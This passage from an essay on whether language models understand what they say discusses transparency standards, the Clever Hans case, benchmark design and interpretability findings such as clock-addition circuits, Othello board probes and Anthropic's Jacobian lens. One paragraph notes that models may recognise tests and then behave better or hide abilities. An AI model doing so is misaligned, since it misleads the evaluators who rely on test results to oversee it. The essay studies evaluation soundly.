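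Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that later training weakens their argument, because developers then reward models for correct answers and for reaching goals as well as for sounding human. A program that checks a sum does not treat the answer as a sign of anything further, so it is not a receiver in their sense. They still think that models resemble us mainly because of their earlier training on human text. That training may explain why a model writes its solution in the style of a textbook, but not why the solution is correct.

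Correct answers to new problems therefore restore much of Pargetter's argument, because the rival explanation from training no longer accounts for everything we observe. They support the conclusion that the model works the answer out, but they don't show that it does so as a person would, since a pocket calculator also gives correct answers to sums nobody has done before. To have inner grasp, the model would also have to connect the method with other things, for example by noticing that the question has no single answer if the teacher forgets to say which day the year begins on.

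### Whether machines face a stricter standard

A related dispute is about how much explanation we should demand before relying on the opaque software that banks, courts and insurers use to make decisions about people. One can demand a great deal of explanation without claiming that the software understands nothing.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold software to a higher standard of transparency than people, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer can say that he refused an applicant because her income was too low. This does not describe what happened in his brain, and her clothes may have influenced him without his noticing. We accept explanations from him in terms of what he believed and wanted, which is the level of Dennett's intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues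 think we should generally ask for the same kind of explanation from software. For example, an insurer's program might tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had driven less at night. They accept stricter demands on both people and machines when more is at stake.

Young (2022) reports a similar explanation from psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think the public objects to opaque algorithms because people wrongly believe they understand how humans make decisions.

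Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard with two arguments. The first starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability system, which pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing would not help anyone prevent another crash. Engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. An explanation at this level might help with human errors too, but we can seldom give one, whereas people design software and can change it. Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Since more transparency is feasible for software, Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should normally demand more of it from software than from people.

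Their second argument is that some systems can't be explained in terms of beliefs. A program that detects dogs in photographs may rely on a quantity computed by multiplying powers and roots of several pixel values. No ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity, and translating it roughly into everyday terms may misrepresent what the program did, so we can explain the program only by its design. This argument is stronger for image classifiers than for language models, because people often predict a language model's answers by considering what it has been told and what the user wants. Even so, a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

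Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that software may be as transparent as people but argues that it is opaque in a different way. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone. A judge may be prejudiced without knowing it, but usually in ways that we have learned to expect. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so their decisions may be unfair in new ways, and the unfairness may be hidden in new ways too.

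This is the same uniformity that Hyslop needed for his defence of Mill. We usually don't need to know how a neighbour's brain works, because it is much like our own and we have long experience of how people with such brains behave. Hill does not think that being human matters in itself. If some people were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, and as indifferent to our concerns as those systems might be, we should not trust them with our decisions either. If there were only one kind of AI, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as people are, there might be no relevant difference. Long experience with one language model can therefore tell us a good deal about that model, but less about its successor, which developers may have trained on different data and for different goals.

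## What behavioural tests can establish without looking inside

Long experience of a system can mislead us if it all comes from similar situations. In 1904, thousands of people in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans tap out the answers to sums with his hoof. He seemed to spell words, name musical notes and know the day of the week for a given date. Expert animal trainers watched for months and saw nobody signal to him. Hans answered strangers when his owner, von Osten, was away, which made fraud unlikely. The psychologist Carl Stumpf was ready to accept that the horse could think in concepts if nothing else would explain the facts.

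### What the questioner knew and what the horse could see

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst tested Hans that autumn and published the results in 1907. According to the English translation, *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), he began by varying what the questioner knew. He asked Hans to tap out numbers shown on cards. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 when the questioner couldn't see the card. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the answers.

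Hans evidently needed help from someone who knew the answer. To find out how he got that help, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 2 of 35 trials when he couldn't see the questioner, and in 50 of 56 when the questioner stepped into view. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them alone can't explain his failures.

When the horse Hans wore smaller blinders, he kept trying to peer round the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans saw nobody, which made it look as if Hans did not need to see the questioner.

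Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Pfungst could get Hans to tap any number by making them on purpose, and could make him fail by suppressing them.

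Pfungst had excellent reason to conclude that Hans couldn't add, even though he never examined the horse's brain and could not have explained how seeing a head move made Hans stop tapping his hoof. Step 2 of the sceptical argument is that we can judge whether a system understands only if we know how it produces its outputs. That would rule out Pfungst's conclusion unless a rough idea of the process is enough, and Pfungst got his rough idea from behaviour.

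In most earlier demonstrations, the questioner knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. Hans would have succeeded under those conditions whether he was adding or watching the questioner's head, so more demonstrations of the same kind could not have shown which he was doing. Pfungst looked for conditions under which the two explanations predicted different behaviour, and we can do the same with a language model.

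### How much a few problems can show

Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem either by a general method that succeeds on 90% of fresh problems or by memorised patterns that fit only 10% of them, and we start at even odds between the two. A right answer is nine times more likely if the model has the method, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the method by nine. Each wrong answer divides them by nine. After three right answers, the odds are 9³, or 729 to 1, in favour of the method. After five, they are 59,049 to 1. If the model gets four right and two wrong, two of the right answers cancel the wrong ones and the odds are 81 to 1.

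This calculation assumes that, under either explanation, success on one problem doesn't make success on the next more likely. But suppose a teacher has written five problems whose answers are all half the largest number in the question. A model that has memorised this pattern will get all five right, and one that has memorised other patterns will get all five wrong. If there is a 10% chance that a model without the method has memorised this pattern, the chance that it gets all five right is also 10%, instead of one in 100,000. A model with the general method gets all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The odds in favour of the method are then 5.9 to 1, down from 9 to 1 after one problem. More problems of the same kind would lower the odds further, because a model with the method would sometimes get one wrong, while a model that had memorised the pattern would not.

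Even a small chance of a shortcut greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model without the method has a shortcut that solves all five problems, and the first calculation applies otherwise. Five right answers then give odds of about 59 to 1, a thousand times lower than before. Testers therefore learn more by varying their problems than by adding more of the same kind. Even high odds favour the method only over the rival explanation that the testers considered.

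### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work for people partly because certain abilities go together. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, attribute this to the limited number of ways people misunderstand a concept. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake with every example, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the error. But if a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it may answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

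Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce its own example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% at editing them. For judging examples, the failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so about 28% of the answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

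The forum post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that the study has no human comparison group, and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The criticism is fair, because the study's central claim is that people don't fail in this way. The post's writer still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the study's scaling, but the researchers had scaled only the rate for judging examples.

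The study is good evidence that a correct definition from these models was a much weaker sign that they could use the concept than it would have been from a person. The models still used the concepts correctly more often than not, so the study doesn't show that they understood nothing. Anyone who cites it to show that models lack understanding has also given up step 2, because Mancoridis and colleagues only asked the models questions and marked the answers.

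All seven models are now old. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting an important phrase or replacing key words. Most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes inventing reasons to do so. Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient. The researchers had expected the models to recognise the correct definitions, which were probably in the training text, and to miss the subtle errors.

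If Ejaz and colleagues had used only false definitions, most of the models would have looked like experts, but a program that rejected every definition would have got full marks. They needed the correct definitions for the same reason that Pfungst needed trials in which Hans wore blinders but could still see the questioner. A careful engineer might also object to some of the standard's wording, so a model that rejects a correct definition has not necessarily misunderstood it.

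### The same problem in other words

If a model has memorised the answer to a problem, it should fail when the numbers change, whereas a general method should still work. For a test called GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics problems and made 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers suggested that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

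Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis allowed for the fact that fifty variants of one problem are not fifty separate pieces of evidence. The variants also contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. Phi-2 did about as well on the variants as on the originals once it could write a program to do the sums, so it had probably known which sums to do and got them wrong. Only two models remained for which they could find no explanation except learned patterns. All 20 models were small and are now out of date, but the result shows how easily a test meant to change one thing can change another.

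Some newer tests disguise a problem without changing it. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from a difficult American school competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text around the edge of a rectangle, and told the models how to undo each disguise. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly coped, but the accuracy of models with public weights fell by up to 54% on average. Changes made by experts can be harder to handle. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b's success rate on one olympiad problem fell from 70% to 20% after experts altered it without changing the answer. This is only one problem, but a general method for solving it should also have worked on the altered version.

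A model's average score can hide changes in which questions it answers correctly. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) changed the logic of puzzles without changing the answers, for example by moving a blue book from the right of a yellow one to the left when this did not affect the solution. On one set of puzzles, the model Gemma 3 27B was right about 81% of the time before the changes and 82% afterwards, but it failed some puzzles it had solved before and solved others it had failed.

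How consistently a model answers seems to depend largely on how good it is at the task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models questions from six collections and presented each question in 24 ways. Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. When the models judged whether film reviews were favourable, they were right 95% to 97% of the time, and they gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had been scattered at random, they would have done so for between 33% and 54% of the reviews. So inconsistent answers about graduate-level science don't show that a model is equally inconsistent at everything.

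Testers can also make a problem impossible to answer and check whether the model's response points this out. Recognising where a method stops applying is part of inner grasp, and a model that only follows a familiar pattern will tend to calculate an answer anyway. Golsefid (2026) tested four models this way in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. The best of them, o4-mini, solved 98% of the original school problems and did almost as well when they were paraphrased or contained typing errors. When essential information was missing, the four models flagged it 92% to 95% of the time. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise (for instance, that a baker with 40 loaves sold 60), three of the models flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise worked out a number.

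The instructions asked for a number, which may have encouraged this. But the models had the same instructions when information was missing, and they usually objected then. The smallest model, phi4-mini, objected to impossible premises 47% of the time, although it was the worst at the original problems. In these models, being better at sums did not go with being better at noticing when a sum makes no sense. People have similar blind spots. According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets one school problem wrong, but the problem is something of a trick question that people also get wrong.

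### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what she does on a particular occasion, because she can make a mistake despite knowing better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies this distinction to models that wrote proofs containing obviously invalid steps. When the researchers asked the same models separately whether the conclusion of one of these steps followed, the models always answered correctly and even rated the question as trivial. A beginner who made such a mistake in a proof would usually repeat it when asked about it directly. The paper concludes that the models have the competence but don't apply it consistently.

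Mancoridis and colleagues found much the same pattern and drew almost the opposite conclusion. They think that if a model writes a bad rhyme and then recognises that it is bad, its concept of rhyme is incoherent. Which conclusion is right depends partly on what we mean by understanding. A model that can't reliably write rhymes can't use the concept competently, however well it judges them, but it may still have some inner grasp of the concept that it fails to apply when writing.

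But if we could always blame performance, no failure would count against a model. Anyone defending the model should say what got in the way, so that testers can remove that obstacle without giving away the answer. Długosz and colleagues did this when they let phi-2 write a program to do its sums. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly in the test by Golikov and colleagues because it refused many of the disguised problems, and we can't tell from a refusal whether it could have solved them. If nobody can find an obstacle whose removal lets the model succeed, it probably lacks the ability.

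### What models could do by late 2026

Conclusions about what models can't do have often gone out of date within months. In April 2026, *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reported that every leading model scored below 10% on 25 research-level mathematics problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

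Claude can't have memorised this proof, because nobody had one. It also can't have merely imitated the way proofs sound, because a fluent but invalid argument would have failed Lean's check. Blind trial and error is implausible too, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem. Some of the credit for the strategy belongs to Alpöge, who guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is still overwhelming evidence of competent use. To test how well Claude grasps why the proof works, a mathematician could question it as Turing's examiner did, for example by asking which steps would fail if she weakened an assumption.

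In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the final answer right on 49. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several answers that the researchers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Clever Hans, who took his cues from his questioner, would have repeated the questioner's mistakes. The model can't have got those answers from the people who set the problems, so it must have worked them out in some way.

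ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new by putting it in unfamiliar interactive environments without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These scores are good evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar rules and use them. The gap between them also shows that a low score can be partly due to the setup. The scores alone don't show how well the model's approach would work in environments built on quite different principles.

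In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task taken from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Picking out the key findings requires understanding how they relate to the question, so these failures are evidence that the models did not fully understand the research. Some of the failures may have had other causes, such as the models not knowing what Epoch AI's readers already knew. Repeating the tasks with that background provided would help test this.

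### Leaks, untested conditions and recognised tests

A good score is weaker evidence of understanding if the answers were in the training text. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, tested models on problems from a university mathematics competition, many of which are on the internet. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the originals, but its score fell by 19.6 percentage points when the researchers changed the variables and constants. Leaks are still a concern with newer models. *FrontierOR* (2026) takes problems from published optimisation research and rewrites them to try to conceal their sources, but Claude Fable 5 still showed signs of familiarity with 57.2% of the source papers.

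A model may know a paper without using it to answer. When the researchers removed every task that any model seemed to recognise, one of Fable 5's main scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.66, and the same models still led. But the researchers acknowledge that the check could have missed some leaks. Problems are safer tests while they remain unpublished, and asking for a proof of an open conjecture is safer still.

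Testers can also fail to think of the condition that matters. o4-mini solved 98% of ordinary school problems, but nobody could have known from this that it would accept nearly every impossible premise. A model is far too small to be a lookup table, but this doesn't tell us where its methods stop working. Varied tests reduce the chance of missing an important weakness, though they can't rule it out. Some knowledge of how the model works could suggest where to look.

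A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability. There is evidence that some models recognise tests without saying so. This is a serious problem for predicting how a model will behave outside tests. It matters less when a model answers new problems correctly, because the model still has to work out the answers, as a pupil does in an exam.

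## What has been found inside language models

Researchers have worked out almost completely how a few small networks do a single task. For large language models, they have explained only parts of how the models produce some answers. In the best of this work, they predict how altering a particular activation will change the output, then alter it and check.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation concerns a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add the way a clock does, where the count starts again after twelve, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network's count started again after 113 numbers, giving 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained it on 30% of them.

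The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them, it got nearly all the other sums right too. A table of the training sums could not have supplied those answers.

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock's hand, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It combines these using two identities from school trigonometry:

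cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so ten o'clock is at 300 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. Three hours make 90 degrees, which has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The identities for adding angles give (0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87 for the cosine of the sum, and (−0.87 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5 for its sine. The angle with that cosine and sine is 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

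The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. One o'clock scores 1, the highest possible, but two o'clock is only 30 degrees away and scores 0.87. Using several circles widens this gap. Suppose a second circle puts 150 degrees between successive hours. One o'clock scores 1 on this circle as well, but two o'clock scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for one o'clock, 0 for two o'clock, and no more than 1 for any other hour. The actual network used five circles.

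Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Without the five circles, the network did no better than guessing. When they instead removed all the other circles it might have used, it did slightly better than with nothing removed.

The researchers could also follow the method's development during training. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotation method while the memorised answers were still in place. The training program also kept pulling all the weights towards zero, which eventually cleared out the memorised answers. Results on new sums suddenly improved only after this. While the network contained both the memorised answers and the general method, anyone testing it on new sums would have seen little sign of the method.

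Similar networks can learn different ways to add. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some networks in which attention could not vary with the numbers. One of these also placed the numbers on a circle, but then found the point halfway between the two being added. On a clock face, the halfway points between 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all lie in the same direction from the centre, and those between 9 and 4, 8 and 5, and 7 and 6 lie in the opposite direction. The halfway points for all pairs that add up to one o'clock therefore lie on a single line, and the network can work out the answer from which line the point is on.

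This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, as one and seven are, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which lies on every line. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

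The difference between the two methods hardly matters to the question of understanding, because both replace a table with a few circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract method.

Researchers used to think that networks trained to multiply on such a clock used a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method looked messy because researchers had analysed multiplication with tools suited to addition. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. On this clock, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 is 12 and 12 − 7 is 5. The network can therefore multiply by adding exponents, which it does by rotation. Researchers who find no tidy method in a network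 may only lack the right way to describe it.

### A board that nobody described

Unlike arithmetic, which is only about numbers, text is about things outside the text, so a closer comparison is a network that learns from a record of events without seeing the events themselves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained such a network on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares, and turn over any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of their own.

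Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each recorded only as a list of squares. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. After training, only about one in 10,000 of the moves it predicted was illegal. They trained another version without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which excluded nearly a quarter of all possible games. It still chose legal moves in those games, so it had not simply memorised openings.

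They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the best probes were correct about 98% of the time. To see whether the network used this information, they changed its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions changed to the moves legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in its training data.

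Li's probes were small neural networks, so they might have worked out the board themselves rather than reading it from the network. In 2023, Neel Nanda found that much simpler probes also worked if they were trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. The network represents discs this way, which makes sense because the same rule then applies to both players. Together with Li's interventions, Nanda's finding is good evidence that the network meets Harding's conditions for representing the board.

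A network can also predict well without a coherent picture of its subject. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The transformers nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route. Two journeys at the same junction with the same destination should allow the same next turns, but the transformers often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that would fit one model's directions, it included streets that don't exist and flyovers across other streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

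Vafa and colleagues applied similar tests to Othello. A network trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most of the positions that random play produces, so championship games contain less information about the rules. Whether a network learned the board therefore depended on its training data, even when the task was the same.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa's group trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. The group then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which anyone who understood Newton's law of gravitation could work out from the orbit. Its answers did not fit any sensible law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The group also found that networks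 trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

The failures of these networks show that accurate prediction is not enough to establish that a model has a coherent representation of the world. Li's work does not contradict this, because an internal representation of the board can be accurate enough for choosing legal moves without being a good basis for learning something else about the game. It is therefore useful to test what a model can do with a representation, as well as whether a probe can find it. The networks that failed were small and trained only on taxi routes, orbits or game moves, so their failures don't show that large language models have equally incoherent representations.

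### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have connected two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

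Researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate what Haiku's neurons do. It has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. The researchers traced which features affected which others and drew a diagram of how Haiku reached its answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital city, and these, together with the Texas features, led to "Austin".

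This diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers tested whether it also held for Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also gave Haiku the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, and noted which features were active for California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the sentence still contained "Dallas". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concludes that Haiku combines independent facts.

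That conclusion is right but incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku reaches "Austin" both by way of Texas and by a more direct route. They also say that their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful examples to report. So the Dallas case shows that Haiku can connect two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

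The same research found signs of concepts that don't depend on a particular language. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Haiku used many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness, and then produced the answer in the language of the question. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. We would have little reason to expect this overlap if Haiku had only learned which words go together in each language.

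Haiku sometimes also chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the line began. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they activated features for "green" instead, it wrote one ending in "green". The researchers had expected to show that the model did not plan, so it is less likely that they saw planning because they were looking for it. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied.

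A much cruder mechanism affects whether Haiku answers questions about people. Haiku declines by default, but features that respond to familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, switch this refusal off. A familiar name is often a good sign that Haiku has information about the person. If it has none beyond the name, the same features can switch the refusal off by mistake, and Haiku makes up an answer. When the researchers activated these features artificially, Haiku answered that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess.

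### The words a model could say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more general finding in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied newer models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked for activations that would make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later.

Suppose we slightly change one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. The numbers that come out of the last layer will change too, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. Mathematicians call a table of all these rates of change a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this table for a thousand texts and averaged it. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream after the last layer at position t′, which is the same as t or later, the average is

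J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

To read an activation h from that layer, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's own final step:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) h)).

Here, norm rescales the vector, W is the table that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that h tends to make the model output. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. Averaging across texts matters because an activation may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to one text.

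The lens also gives each token a direction in the space of activations. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer.

Its influence is much greater than this share suggests. For example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new step 70% of the time across 50 questions with an unstated middle step.

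To check whether the direction for "ant" simply contains some of the direction for "6", the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

The model can also use the same direction to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced the direction for France with the one for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to questions about France. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model often works with numbers outside the J-space, or the lens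 does not capture how it represents them.

Another swap shows that the model relies on the J-space for some uses of a piece of information but not others. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

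So the model has information about the language in at least two forms, one it uses to answer questions about the language and another it uses to write in it. Similarly, a native speaker may always put her adjectives in the right order without being able to state the rule, while a learner may be able to state the rule but get the order wrong. But in the model, the researchers could change one form and leave the other alone.

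Sometimes information enters the J-space only when the model needs to talk about it or reason with it. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed length, it breaks the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appear in the lens until someone asks how long a line is. In one case, the model answered "46". After the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered "65", but the same change did not affect its line breaks.

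Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active directions in the J-space at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It could still write fluently, classify film reviews, find answers in a passage and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. It did better on school mathematics when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, probably because it could then use the intermediate results it had written.

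The model also did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. If a model can lose most of its ability to combine facts silently and still get about the same mark, the mark is weak evidence of that ability, and two-step questions are a much better test of it.

### What others make of the J-space

Neel Nanda, one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, repeated some of the experiments with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with public weights. Nanda had led the work on addition and now leads a team at Google DeepMind. He reports that the core claims held up. Swaps between languages worked, and swapping the item represented inside the model had a weak effect on its output. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks may be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker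 model.

Nanda's results on two-step questions are less reassuring. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. He suggests his questions were too easy. A model might represent France and Paris as variations on a general Frenchness, so it would need only that Frenchness and the idea of a capital to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. If so, replacing France also partly replaces Paris, and the model may not have taken two steps. He thinks this explanation is unlikely for Anthropic's models because of the difference in timing. He is persuaded that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens shows part of it.

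Nanda's group also found that when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun. When the researchers pushed its activations away from those tokens, it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. They used only a few hand-picked prompts and call the result preliminary. If it holds up, it would be evidence of a step that specifically helps the model work out what a sentence means.

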